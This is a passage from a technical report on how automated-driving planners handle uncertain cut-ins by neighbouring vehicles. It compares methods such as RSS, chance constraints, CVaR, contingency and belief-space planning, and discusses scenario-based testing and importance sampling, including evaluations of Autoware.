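| Plan over beliefs | 1.0 m/s² | 0.05 m/s² |

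### The most likely future

The simplest planner picks the future with the highest probability and avoids a collision only with that one:

minimise J(x, u), subject to no collision with ŷ, where ŷ is the most likely path

If the predicted probability of a cut-in is 20%, the planner ignores it and holds its speed. If the neighbour then moves over, the ego vehicle must brake at 5.0 m/s² from the two-second mark. The rule documented for Autoware's cruise module has the same weakness. The planner also flips between holding speed and braking when the probability wavers around 50%.

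### Every reachable future

A robust planner avoids the whole reachable set R(t):

minimise J(x, u), subject to no collision with any position in R(t), at every time t

That set includes futures in which the neighbour moves over and brakes. If the planner assumes braking of up to 4 m/s², the neighbour could stop within 50 m. The ego vehicle would then have 80 m to stop from 30 m/s, which requires braking at 5.6 m/s² immediately. It would brake this hard for every car in the same position.

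In an early compromise, *Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the reachable set for only the first 0.5 seconds of a four-second plan and a single forecast for the other 3.5 seconds. Its optimiser, the iterative linear quadratic regulator (ILQR), starts from a rough path, approximates the car's motion and the cost function near that path, solves the simpler problem, and repeats until the path stops improving. The constrained version adds a penalty that grows steeply as the path nears an obstacle.

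Pan and colleagues simulated a cut-in in which a car 5 m ahead, travelling at 12 m/s, crossed into the ego lane in three seconds while the ego vehicle aimed for 15 m/s. The ego vehicle slowed, steered aside and then followed the car. They then made the test harder until the planner failed, which happened when the other car travelled at about 8 m/s and changed lanes in 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, faster than a car can realistically move. In a separate test, a car sped up while the ego vehicle was overtaking it. The planner collided with the car when it used only the single forecast, but avoided the collision when it also used the reachable set.

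Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the planner's safety is guaranteed is too strong. The planner uses a steep penalty rather than a strict limit, so the optimiser can still give up some safety to improve other terms in its objective. The simulated lanes were also 6 m wide, which left far more room to steer aside than an ordinary motorway lane does. If the 5 m was the distance between bumpers, a closing speed of 3 m/s required braking of only 0.9 m/s².

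### Fail-safe manoeuvres

Another way to limit caution is to keep an emergency manoeuvre in reserve. The planner may choose any motion that leaves the vehicle able, after the next step, to brake or steer to a safe state. This state is usually called a *minimal risk condition*, such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

In the running example, with the emergency brakes assumed earlier, the ego vehicle does not have to start braking until about 2.05 seconds. A fail-safe planner could keep the vehicle's speed constant for almost that long and then brake at up to 7.6 m/s². This prevents the collision if the neighbour holds its speed, but passengers and the driver behind would notice the hard braking, so a fail-safe manoeuvre works better as a last resort than as a way to choose everyday motion.

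Verkuijlen (2024), in *Advancing Safety in Highway Automated Driving*, points out that fail-safe planners that assume the worst case can fail to find a solution when an obstacle appears late. In that case, one earlier design reused its previous plan and ignored the newest measurement. Verkuijlen's planner accepts a small collision risk and minimises it, with a backup controller that always returns some motion but can't guarantee a safe one. The planner avoided a collision in all six simulated emergencies, but six are too few to show how often it would fail.

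### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A planner can guard against everything a neighbour could *reasonably* do, rather than everything it could physically do. In 2017, the driver-assistance company Mobileye turned this idea into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which define one safe distance along the lane and another across it.

The longitudinal safe distance lets the rear car stop even if the front car brakes as hard as RSS assumes it might:

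d_long = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2c (or zero, if this is negative)

The rear car travels at *v* and the front car at *w*. During its response time ρ, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*. After that it brakes at *b* or more, while the front car brakes at *c* or less. With illustrative values of 0.5 s for ρ, 2 m/s² for *a*, 5 m/s² for *b* and 8 m/s² for *c*, the safe distance in the running example is 86 m, but the actual gap is 30 m.

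The lateral safe distance adds up how far each car could still move towards the other before it stops moving sideways:

d_lat = μ + D₁ + D₂, with D = (v + v′)ρ / 2 + v′² / 2b and v′ = v + aρ

This form applies when neither car is moving away from the other. Here *v* is a car's lateral velocity towards the other, and *a* and *b* are now limits on lateral acceleration and lateral braking. The term μ allows for *lateral fluctuation*, the small sideways movements of a car that is keeping its lane.

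With 0.2 m/s² for *a*, 0.8 m/s² for *b* and 0.1 m for μ, a neighbour drifting at 1 m/s needs 1.4 m of side clearance. It starts with 1.7 m, so the lateral distance becomes unsafe after 0.3 seconds, before the neighbour's side touches the line at 0.85 seconds. A neighbour wandering at 0.2 m/s needs only 0.3 m, so the rule doesn't flag it. The rule separates this cut-in from ordinary wander quite well if the tracker measures lateral velocity accurately.

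RSS also uses μ to define when a car is moving sideways. A drift that returns to where it began without going further than μ/2 doesn't count. Applied strictly, that definition depends on what the car does next, which an investigator can check in a recording but a planner on the road has to estimate.

**Who must respond.** A situation is dangerous under RSS only when the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short, and who has to act depends on which became too short last. In the running example, the longitudinal distance is too short from the start, which is harmless while the cars are in separate lanes. The neighbour's drift then makes the lateral distance too short, so the neighbour has to stop moving over. If the neighbour had moved in more than 86 m ahead and slowed down later, the longitudinal distance would have become too short last, and the ego vehicle would have had to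 brake.

RSS also requires the ego vehicle to avoid any collision, including one caused by a careless driver, if it can do so without causing another. It leaves how early and how gently to act up to the planner.

Ordinary cut-ins often break the longitudinal rule. With the same illustrative values and both cars at 50 km/h, the safe distance is 17 m, but the median gap at entry in the Waymo recordings was 7.58 m. A car that always braked firmly until it had restored the full distance would brake firmly after many harmless cut-ins. Restoring the gap gradually is more sensible when the new front car isn't braking.

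The guarantee holds only if other drivers stay within the assumed limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s², the safe distance in the example should have been 91 m. More cautious limits cover more drivers but require gaps that dense traffic doesn't provide. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of fail-safe planners, whose guarantees assume that other drivers behave as modelled, for example by following traffic rules. If a driver doesn't, the fail-safe manoeuvre may itself provoke a collision.

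Defenders of RSS reply that every safety guarantee needs some assumption about other people, and that its assumptions are numbers that engineers can measure and regulators can change. They add that a vehicle that follows the rules won't be the one that causes a collision, even if someone else exceeds the limits. The reply is convincing about responsibility, but RSS doesn't protect passengers from a neighbouring driver who cuts in and brakes harder than the formula allows for.

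*Probabilistic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Naumann, 2020) extends RSS to lane changes, right-of-way rules and areas hidden from the sensors. These extensions clarify each driver's duties to the others. The planner still needs probabilities to decide how to drive comfortably within those limits.

### Limits on collision probability

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of a collision without demanding that it be zero:

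minimise J(x, u), subject to P(collision) ≤ ε

For a forecast with several weighted futures, that probability is a weighted sum:

P(collision) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Each *w* is the probability of one future, and each *P* is the probability that the plan leads to a collision if that future occurs. If a cut-in has a 20% chance and ε is 1%, the plan may have at most a 5% risk of collision if the cut-in happens, because 20% of 5% is 1%. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives a solvable approximation of this problem for Gaussian mixtures and adds an extra margin when the mixture is estimated from a limited number of samples.

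The rule's behaviour changes abruptly near the limit. In the opening table, the planner chooses one braking level and does not revise it. If the cut-in has a 20% chance, holding speed is far too risky, so the planner brakes at 1.67 m/s² as though the cut-in were certain. If the chance is 0.5%, it falls within the 1% allowance, so the planner ignores the cut-in. A forecast error of half a percentage point can switch the planner between these two actions, and the single-peaked forecast described earlier understated a 1% chance of conflict as 0.004%.

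A chance constraint also doesn't account for severity, so a light touch counts the same as a crash at 10 m/s. The designer also has to specify whether the limit applies to each time step or to the whole plan. If ε is 0.1% at each of 40 time steps, the risk over the whole plan could be as high as 4%.

### Limits on the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. It is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes:

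minimise J(x, u), subject to CVaR_α(L) ≤ limit

Let the loss *L* be the speed at impact, or zero if there is no collision, and let α be 10%. Suppose the cut-in has a 0.5% chance of happening, and the ego vehicle would hit the neighbour at 10 m/s if it held its speed. Cut-ins then make up one twentieth of the worst 10% of outcomes, so the CVaR is 0.5 m/s. If the CVaR limit is 0.1 m/s, the planner has to reduce the impact speed to 2 m/s, which requires braking at 1.6 m/s². The chance constraint had no effect in the same situation.

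CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare bad outcome by 1/α, up to a maximum weight of 1. With α at 10%, a 2% chance of a cut-in carries the same weight as a 20% chance would in an ordinary average. The rule therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities, not deliberately inflated ones such as those from Song's model.

Planners usually estimate CVaR from samples. In *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), the planner draws several futures, measures how far each would bring the ego vehicle inside a required safety distance, sorts these shortfalls and penalises the largest. The estimate is unreliable for rare events. The worst 1% of 256 samples is two or three futures, and if none of them contains a cut-in, the calculated risk is zero.

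A strict risk limit can also leave the planner with no acceptable motion. According to *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), requiring zero risk at every step may make the problem unsolvable. The paper instead lets the planner exceed the limit by a bounded amount, with a penalty for doing so.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) instead adjusts the required safety margin to how well the planner understands the other driver:

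required margin = h + κ(1/β − 1)

*h* is the basic margin and β measures clarity, with 1 meaning no uncertainty about the driver's characteristics. At a clarity of 0.5 the extra margin is κ, and at 0.8 it is a quarter of κ. The ego vehicle therefore keeps more distance at first and reduces it as the driver's characteristics become clearer. The method needs a reliable measure of clarity, since an overconfident predictor would shrink the margin too early.

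### How caution can block all progress

A single safe plan becomes harder to find as traffic grows. Suppose five neighbours each have an independent 5% chance of entering the space the ego vehicle wants to use. The chance that all five stay out is 77%. A planner that needs one fixed path with a collision probability below 1% can't use that space and has to wait. Other cars replace these five as they leave, so the planner keeps waiting. Roboticists call this the *frozen robot problem*.

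A fixed path is too cautious because it ignores the ego vehicle's ability to react. It has to be safe against every combination of the other cars' possible movements for the whole planning period. The intentions of five cars may all be uncertain now, but two seconds later most of the cars will have shown what they are doing.

Freezing is also not a safe default. Naumann notes that over-cautious driving can confuse other drivers or tempt them into risky overtaking.

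### Contingency planning

A contingency plan has one shared beginning and a separate continuation for each future. In the running example, the ego vehicle eases off now, then brakes harder if the neighbour moves in or speeds up again if it doesn't. Zheng and colleagues write the problem in a form that simplifies to:

minimise Σ w_b J(x_b, u_b), subject to:

- no collision in any branch *b*
- u_b(t) = u_c(t) for any two branches *b* and *c*, until the time when the planner can tell them apart

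The first condition requires each branch to be safe in its own future. The second requires the branches to share the same commands until the planner can tell which future it is in. Without the second condition, the planner could return a solution that brakes from the start in the cut-in branch and holds speed in the other, but a real car can't do both at once.

In the running example, suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds. Its closing speed falls from 10 to 8 m/s, and the gap is 12 m instead of the 10 m it would be without braking. If the neighbour cuts in, the ego vehicle then needs to brake at 8²/(2 × 12), or 2.67 m/s², instead of 5.0 m/s². If the neighbour stays in its lane, the ego vehicle has lost 2 m/s of speed. A driver behind who copies the braking 1.15 seconds later ends up 2.3 m closer to the ego vehicle.

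The table compares several first actions. Discomfort is the square of each deceleration multiplied by its duration, and the later braking gets a weight of 20% because the cut-in happens only one time in five.

| Braking for the first 2 s | Speed lost if the neighbour stays | Deceleration then needed for a cut-in | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 10.0 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s | 3.7 m/s² | 7.1 |
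| 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s | 2.7 m/s² | 6.3 |
| 1.67 m/s² | 3.3 m/s | 1.67 m/s² | 7.8 |

When the probability of a cut-in is 20%, the best choice is to brake at about 1 m/s². The best value rises to 1.6 m/s² at 50% and falls to 0.4 m/s² at 5%. Because it changes smoothly with the probability, a small forecasting error causes only a small error in braking.

The probabilities affect comfort, but the planner must keep a collision-free plan available for every branch, however unlikely. Suppose the road is wet and the ego vehicle can brake at no more than 4 m/s². To avoid a collision in the cut-in branch, it has to brake at about 0.4 m/s² or more in the first two seconds, even if the cut-in has only a 0.5% chance of happening.

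**When the neighbour takes longer to decide.** *Parallel Branch Model Predictive Control on GPUs* (2025) makes the standard assumption that the planner knows the neighbour's decision exactly after the branching point. Its example is a yielding car, but a drifting car may stay near the line for longer than the plan assumes. If the ego vehicle keeps braking at 1 m/s² and the cut-in becomes clear only after 2.5 seconds, it must then brake at 3.5 m/s². After three seconds, it must brake at 5.4 m/s², twice the rate planned for a cut-in. A planner that recomputes many times a second can brake harder in the meantime, but only if it detects that the decision is taking longer than assumed.

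*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long the planner needs to tell the predicted futures apart and how long it can keep every branch of its plan open. At one simulated intersection, the planner needed 1.7 seconds to tell the futures apart confidently but could keep its preferred options open for only 0.9 seconds. It therefore replaced the faster option with a more cautious one that let it delay the decision.

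**Futures missing from the tree.** A contingency plan protects the ego vehicle only in the futures it includes. If the neighbour cuts in and also brakes at 2 m/s² from two seconds onwards, the ego vehicle must brake at 4.7 m/s², which is uncomfortable but possible. If the ego vehicle had not started braking early, it would have needed 7.0 m/s². The plan also needs a branch for a driver who moves halfway over and returns, or at least must not speed up again at the first sign of a retreat.

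Zheng and colleagues suggest that a planner could treat a neighbour's choice as settled once the probability of one outcome passes a threshold, for example 95%. That threshold would be dangerous for cut-ins, because the planner would ignore a 4% chance of a cut-in even when the gap is short.

The tree grows too quickly to include every possibility. If four neighbours can each keep their lane, cut in or turn back, there are 81 combinations. Some problems have a simpler structure. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026), a car approaches pedestrians who may cross the road, and four pedestrians require only five branches. In one example, the car starts at 48 km/h with three pedestrians ahead. The branching plan brakes gently but can still stop in the worst case, whereas the comparison planner prepares to stop for every pedestrian whose intention is uncertain.

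Bouzidi and colleagues reduce the tree by grouping futures that leave the ego vehicle similar room to drive. For each group, they keep only the space that is safe in every future and add up the futures' probabilities. This sum avoids the loss caused by Autoware's filter on individual paths. But if more groups remain than the planner can handle, it keeps only the most probable, so it can still discard a rare cut-in.

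### Branching planners against their rivals

Bouzidi and colleagues tested their planner in 100 random merges with three other vehicles. The ego vehicle was the one looking for a gap, so the results concern uncertainty about whether other vehicles will make room, not whether one will cut in. A neural network supplied six possible paths for each vehicle.

| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Mean speed | Computing time |
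|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely future only | 87% | 7% | 6% | 6.8 m/s | 36 ms |
| One plan for four futures | 87% | 13% | 0% | 6.4 m/s | 64 ms |
| Branching, four likeliest futures | 92% | 7% | 1% | 7.8 m/s | 233 ms |
| Branching, two grouped futures | 96% | 4% | 0% | 8.2 m/s | 64 ms |

These failures follow from the optimisation problems. The planner that followed the most likely future collided, and the planner with one path for all futures gave up most often. Branching avoided both failures. Adding a third branch did not change the merging results, which suggests that for a single merge, having the right two branches matters more than having many.

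With no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3%. Chance could easily explain the difference between zero collisions and one, but probably not the difference between zero and six. The simulated drivers all followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap ahead, so there was no sideways movement to predict. The experiment supports branching as a way to handle several possible futures, but it provides little evidence of how well the planner would cope with a driver who drifts, hesitates and turns back.

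Learned planners have adopted the same structure. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model, as Autoware's Diffusion Planner does, to generate short shared segments, each followed by several longer branches. Zheng and colleagues point out that CoPlanner branches at a fixed time and doesn't guarantee that a safe continuation will exist at the next planning step. They recommend that each branch end in a state from which the car can provably stay safe, and that a fast safety filter run alongside the planner to handle cases the tree leaves out.

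### Planning over beliefs

A contingency plan usually assumes one moment at which the neighbour's intent becomes clear. In reality, the evidence builds up gradually. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) represents this explicitly. The planner keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for every possible state of the traffic, including the intents it can't see. It then looks for a policy π, a rule that gives an action for every belief it might reach:

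maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(x(t), π(b(t)))

*R* is the reward for comfort, progress and safety at each step, *b* is the belief, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The planner updates the belief with each hypothetical observation, much as in the Bayesian filter described earlier. If the neighbour's intent became fully clear at exactly two seconds, the solution for the running example would be the contingency plan of 1 m/s². If the evidence came gradually, the POMDP solution could also cover the case where the intent is still unclear at two seconds.

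The problem is the amount of computation. With three possible actions and three possible observations, each step multiplies the number of cases by nine, so eight half-second steps produce about 43 million cases.

Earlier planners dealt with this by limiting what they considered. *EPSILON* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a predecessor that compared a few complete behaviours, such as yielding or keeping the lane, and held the chosen one for a long time. EPSILON allowed a sequence of such behaviours and used driving knowledge to decide which of the other drivers' intents to examine. It aimed to replan 20 times a second. Another onboard POMDP planner had managed only three to five times a second, even though it chose only speed. Ding and colleagues tested EPSILON on the road in dense city traffic without a detailed map, when most such planners had run only in simulation.

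A more recent system, *Vec-QMDP* (2026), takes its belief from a learned multimodal predictor. It combines three reference paths with sideways shifts of −1, 0 or +1 m to get nine possible actions, each lasting two seconds of an eight-second plan. It then uses the *QMDP approximation*, which scores each action separately in every possible future and averages the results:

Q(b, a) ≈ Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

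This is fast because the planner can calculate the futures in parallel. But it assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the current action. If a neighbour stays near the line for four seconds, the planner keeps assuming that the neighbour's intent will be known after the next step, so it undervalues actions that prepare for a longer wait. For the same reason, it assigns no value to actions meant to reveal that intent.

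Tas built two planners. One weights several manoeuvres by their probability and keeps a fallback available, and the other solves a POMDP by sampling. The first did well in both simulation and driving experiments, but Tas found the POMDP better suited to complex interactions. For a single neighbouring vehicle that may cut in, the POMDP's extra computation is probably hard to justify unless the vehicle's intent is likely to stay unclear for a long time.

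### Predicting how other drivers will react

Slowing down, as in the contingency plan, can tempt an undecided driver to cut in. The methods described so far mostly leave out this influence and treat the neighbour's intent as something the ego vehicle only observes.

In the earlier example, holding speed had an average cost of 10 at a 20% chance of a cut-in. Braking at 1 m/s² has an immediate cost of 2, plus 21.3 if the cut-in happens. Early braking therefore remains the better choice unless it raises the chance of a cut-in from 20% to more than 37.5%. A planner that ignores this effect will open gaps too often in dense traffic.

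*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes both a non-reactive and a reactive planner. The non-reactive planner builds branches by adding random variations to the other driver's current behaviour. The reactive planner uses a model of how that driver responds to the ego vehicle, so it can predict that the driver may brake to make room, which the non-reactive planner would miss.

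Some planners go further and act to learn a driver's intent. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) looks for motions that make a driver's possible intents easier to tell apart. When the ego vehicle wants to change lanes, it could move slightly towards the line and see whether the driver behind makes room. Probing is less attractive when a neighbour is cutting in, because speeding up to see whether the neighbour backs off also shortens the gap.

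Models of other drivers mislead a planner when they assume too much cooperation. A planner that expects the neighbour to give way may hold its speed to discourage a cut-in. If the neighbour cuts in anyway, the ego vehicle has missed its chance to brake early and must brake at the original 5.0 m/s². Game-theoretic planners, which model each driver as pursuing a goal, have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues warn that the performance of these planners depends heavily on getting those goals right. Ding and colleagues encountered this problem on real city streets, where drivers were only "noisily" rational, and added a safety mechanism for aggressive drivers.

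*Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2026) shows errors in both directions in one simulated emergency. The ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s when an obstacle appears 6 m ahead. Another car is 5.5 m behind in the next lane, travelling at 12.5 m/s. The ego vehicle can change lanes safely only if that car slows down.

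| Assumption about the other driver | Result |
|---|---|
| Holds a constant speed | The planner finds no solution and the ego vehicle hits the obstacle |
| Gives way more readily than the driver really does | No collision, but the other car swerves slightly |
| Uncertain, with several driver models and a correction from observed braking | No collision and no swerve |

The first planner sent no steering or braking command after it failed to find a solution, so the crash was partly due to the lack of a backup. Braking alone would at least have softened the impact. The second planner avoided a collision but left some of the avoidance to the other driver. The third checked its plan against the worst of several driver models until it had watched the other car long enough to estimate how that car was responding. The experiment used only one scenario, and its simulated driver came from the same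 family of models as the planner's, so it can't show how the method would handle a person who doesn't brake at all.

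## Building cut-in and lane-change tests

A developer who tests a planner on a few hand-picked cut-ins learns little about the thousands of others it will meet on the road. Testers therefore generate cut-ins in large numbers. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the parameters that describe a cut-in, such as the gap and the closing speed.
2. Estimate from road recordings how often each combination of values occurs.
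3. Draw a sample of combinations.
4. Run the ego vehicle through each one, usually in simulation.
5. Score the runs, for example by counting collisions.

### Choosing the parameters

The simplest description of a cut-in uses two numbers, the gap and the closing speed at one instant. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II*, record both when the neighbouring vehicle crosses the lane marking and assume that vehicle then holds its speed. They divide the gap into steps of 2 m and the closing speed into steps of 0.4 m/s, which gives 3,420 combinations.

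A test that starts at the line crossing leaves out the time when the planner has to work out whether the neighbour is changing lanes. Suppose two neighbours cross the line with the same gap and closing speed. One moved sideways from the middle of a 3.5 m lane at a steady 1.6 m/s, so its centre reached the line in 1.1 seconds. The other followed the idealised 7.6-second lane change and took 3.8 seconds. The ego vehicle had more than three times as long to notice the slower neighbour, but the two cut-ins are the same test when described only by gap and closing speed.

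Starting the test earlier only partly solves the problem if every neighbouring vehicle then follows the same sideways path. The table compares three paths that each move the vehicle 3.5 m sideways in five seconds.

| Sideways path | Offset after 1 s | Time until the offset exceeds ordinary wander (0.24 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lateral speed | 0.70 m | 0.3 s |
| Half a cosine wave | 0.33 m | 0.8 s |
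| Fifth-degree polynomial | 0.20 m | 1.1 s |

A real car can't reach its full lateral speed instantly, so a script with constant lateral speed gives the predictor up to 0.8 seconds more warning than it would get on the road.

Several extra parameters bring back what the two-number description leaves out:

- **Lateral speed and profile** determine how long the predictor has and how clear the early movement is.
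- **Starting offset** matters because some drivers sit off-centre. A neighbour that starts 0.4 m closer to the ego lane and moves at 1 m/s enters the ego vehicle's path 0.4 seconds sooner.
- **Pauses** test planners that expect the neighbour's intent to become clear by a fixed time. A neighbour could stop moving sideways for two seconds with its side on the line, then continue.
- **Indicator use** should include late signals and no signal at all. A predictor that relies on the indicator will do well if every simulated driver signals early.
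- **Braking on entry** turns a harmless gap into a dangerous one, as in the Waymo example.

Aborted lane changes need further parameters, such as how far the neighbour comes over before it turns back.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations to test. Five more parameters with ten values each would turn Feng and colleagues' 3,420 combinations into 342 million. That is too many to run, so the tester has to know which combinations matter.

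### Estimating how often each cut-in occurs

The early studies took their frequencies from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a University of Michigan project that recorded ordinary driving by 2,842 vehicles around Ann Arbor. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used 98 of these vehicles, all cars whose cameras measured lane markings and the distance to other vehicles. It found 403,581 lane changes in front of them. Feng and colleagues allowed slightly longer gaps and found 414,770. The most common combination was a gap of about 14 m with no difference in speed.

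Zhao and colleagues kept only the 173,692 lane changes in which the gap was closing, or 43% of the total. They assume that the neighbour holds its speed, in which case a gap that isn't closing stays safe. But the gap was not closing in most of the cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars, so the filter would discard these, including any in which the neighbour braked shortly afterwards.

Testers also need to know how the parameters depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues found that time to collision varied little with the gap, so they sampled the two values separately. Lateral parameters need the same check. If drivers move over faster when the gap is short, a tester who samples lateral speed and gap separately will generate too few of the most dangerous cut-ins.

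### Importance sampling

Drawing tests at their natural frequency is accurate but slow, because almost all cut-ins are harmless. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. The estimated collision probability is:

P(collision) ≈ (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tests and xᵢ is the cut-in used in test *i*. I(xᵢ) is 1 if the test ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. That cut-in has probability p(xᵢ) on the road, and the tester draws it with probability q(xᵢ). The weight of test *i* is p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

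Suppose one cut-in in 1,000 is severe, and the ego vehicle collides in 10% of severe cut-ins and no others. The true collision probability per cut-in is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. In 1,000 tests that sample cut-ins at their natural frequency, the tester would most likely see no collisions.

Now suppose the tester makes half of the 1,000 tests severe. About 50 of those 500 tests end in a collision. Each has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is:

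50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This answer is correct, and a tester who sampled cut-ins at the rate they occur in real traffic would need more than 500,000 tests to estimate it as precisely.

The ordinary cut-ins in this example have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. A single unexpected collision in one of them would add 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true value. A tester who dropped the ordinary cut-ins would never discover such a collision. The method therefore requires that *q* be above zero wherever a collision is possible.

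Zhao and colleagues introduced this method for cut-ins. They found a good *q* by simulating a batch of lane changes, shifting the sampling towards those that caused the event of interest, and repeating. Their simulated test car had adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on a 2011 Volvo's. One event they measured was a conflict, in which the ego vehicle came within about 9 m behind the neighbour or drew alongside it. Importance sampling needed 364 simulated lane changes to estimate the conflict rate, compared with 5,900 when lane changes were sampled at their natural frequency.

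Simulated lane-change tests using importance sampling reportedly needed about 2,000 to 20,000 times fewer miles than ordinary driving. For conflicts, the reduction was 2,770-fold, but importance sampling reduced the number of lane changes only by a factor of 16. The rest of the reduction came from skipping the 7.64 miles that a car drives, on average, between one closing lane change and the next. The reduction was larger for crashes, which are much rarer. Estimating the crash rate took 4,020 simulated miles instead of 47 million.

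Feng and colleagues choose their tests before observing the vehicle. They give each cut-in a *criticality*, which is its frequency on the road multiplied by the chance that a stand-in driver would crash. The stand-in is the Intelligent Driver Model, fitted to human driving. They draw most tests from the most critical cut-ins and a small share from all the others, in case the real vehicle fails where the stand-in would not.

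That small share matters a great deal for the failures in this report. The stand-in takes over only after the neighbour has crossed the line, so it can't make a wrong prediction from a drift. A vehicle that predicts lateral movement badly may fail in cut-ins that the stand-in handles easily. Importance sampling also can't make up for a missing parameter. If every simulated neighbour moves sideways in the same way, the method gives a precise collision rate only for roads where all drivers do so.

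### The Mcity assessment of Autoware

Liu and colleagues applied the whole procedure to Autoware.Universe, the current branch of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They tested 14 driving skills, which they call behavioural competencies, and Autoware passed six, including responding to a cut-in.

The cut-in test uses 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public set of traffic recordings. It describes each one by the gap and relative speed when the vehicle cutting in starts to move sideways. In simulation, that vehicle holds its forward speed and follows a sine-shaped path into the ego lane. The test sorts combinations of gap and relative speed into five risk levels by the deceleration needed to avoid a collision, assuming the ego vehicle arrives at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).

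| Risk level | Deceleration needed | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 0.27 m/s² | no |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² | yes |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² | yes |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² | yes, most densely |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 m/s² | no |

The upper limit is roughly what tyres can deliver on a dry road, and the other limits come from how hard human drivers braked in the recorded cut-ins. Liu and colleagues drew 36 cases and ran each three times, because Autoware can behave differently in identical situations. None of the 108 runs ended in a collision, but with 36 distinct cases, that is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8% in cases like these.

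The finding that Autoware over-reacted in 81% of runs depends on two measures. The first compares the smallest time to collision in the run with that of a reference car, which brakes at once and just hard enough to avoid contact. Because the reference car leaves no spare gap, a vehicle that keeps a comfortable distance can count as too cautious. By this measure, 92% of the runs were conservative or ultra-conservative. The second measure is the smallest gap as a share of the starting gap, and by this measure only half of the runs were. A run counts towards the 81% if either measure is in a conservative band and neither is in an aggressive or assertive one.

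Autoware also returned to normal speed within a human-like time in every run. The 81% means that Autoware usually kept more distance than it needed. It is not a false-alarm rate, because every run contained a real cut-in. Keeping too much distance is a milder fault than braking for cars that stay in their lanes.

**How Autoware avoided the collisions.** Autoware braked at an average of 1.65 to 2.07 m/s² in every run, whether the situation required 0.11 or 4.88 m/s². In 98 of the 108 runs, it was braking from the moment the neighbouring vehicle began to move sideways. No predictor can recognise a cut-in that early from sideways movement alone. Autoware was probably responding to something else, such as a vehicle very close ahead in the next lane, or was already slowing down. Most runs started with a gap of less than 2 m.

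Earlier slowing would also explain why the runs were easier than planned. Liu and colleagues labelled at least 43 of them high-risk, so each should have required braking at more than 4.41 m/s². When they calculated the required deceleration from the runs, only one exceeded that figure and only two exceeded 2 m/s². The test therefore shows that Autoware can brake moderately to avoid a slightly slower car that enters its lane. It provides little evidence about how well Autoware predicts cut-ins.

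In a companion test, the neighbouring vehicle left its lane in front of the ego vehicle without necessarily completing a lane change. The number of cases and the range of starting gaps were almost the same as before, and Autoware again avoided every collision. But this time 51% of the runs were aggressive before the encroachment ended, and 32% were ultra-conservative.

| | Cut-in | Same-direction encroachment |
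|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 0 of 108 | 0 of 108 |
| Aggressive | 3% | 51% |
| Conservative or ultra-conservative | 81% | 34% |
| Smallest gap as a share of the starting gap (median) | 60% | 19% |
| Average deceleration (median) | 2.01 m/s² | 1.83 m/s² |

In 31 of the encroachment runs, the front of the ego vehicle passed the rear of the neighbour, so the two cars were side by side while the neighbour was leaving its lane. In 12 runs, Autoware braked too gently for the situation.

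Autoware's map-based predictor would fit this pattern, because a partial encroachment may never meet its conditions for a lane change. Liu and colleagues treated Autoware as a black box, so their test can't confirm this. They also scored the encroachment only on longitudinal measures, so passing a neighbour with a metre to spare would count as aggressive, just as passing with 10 cm to spare would, although only the 10 cm pass is alarming.

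The Mcity team also tested real cars on the track. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving passed all ten of its cases, but these involved a left-turning car and a pedestrian, not a cut-in.

### Why another test of Autoware found collisions

The JAIST team found cut-in collisions in the same software at the same ego speed, 30 km/h. Three design differences could explain the contrast.

The first is the closing speed. The demonstrated JAIST collision started with a gap of 11 m and a time to collision of 2.0 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test that combination, since time to collision was at least 3.5 seconds in the Mcity runs with gaps of 4.9 m or more. On their scale, the JAIST cut-in would have counted as low-risk, because immediate braking at 1.4 m/s² would have prevented the collision. The scale assumes that the ego vehicle responds at once, so it underrates the risk of cut-ins that are easy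 to avoid but hard to predict.

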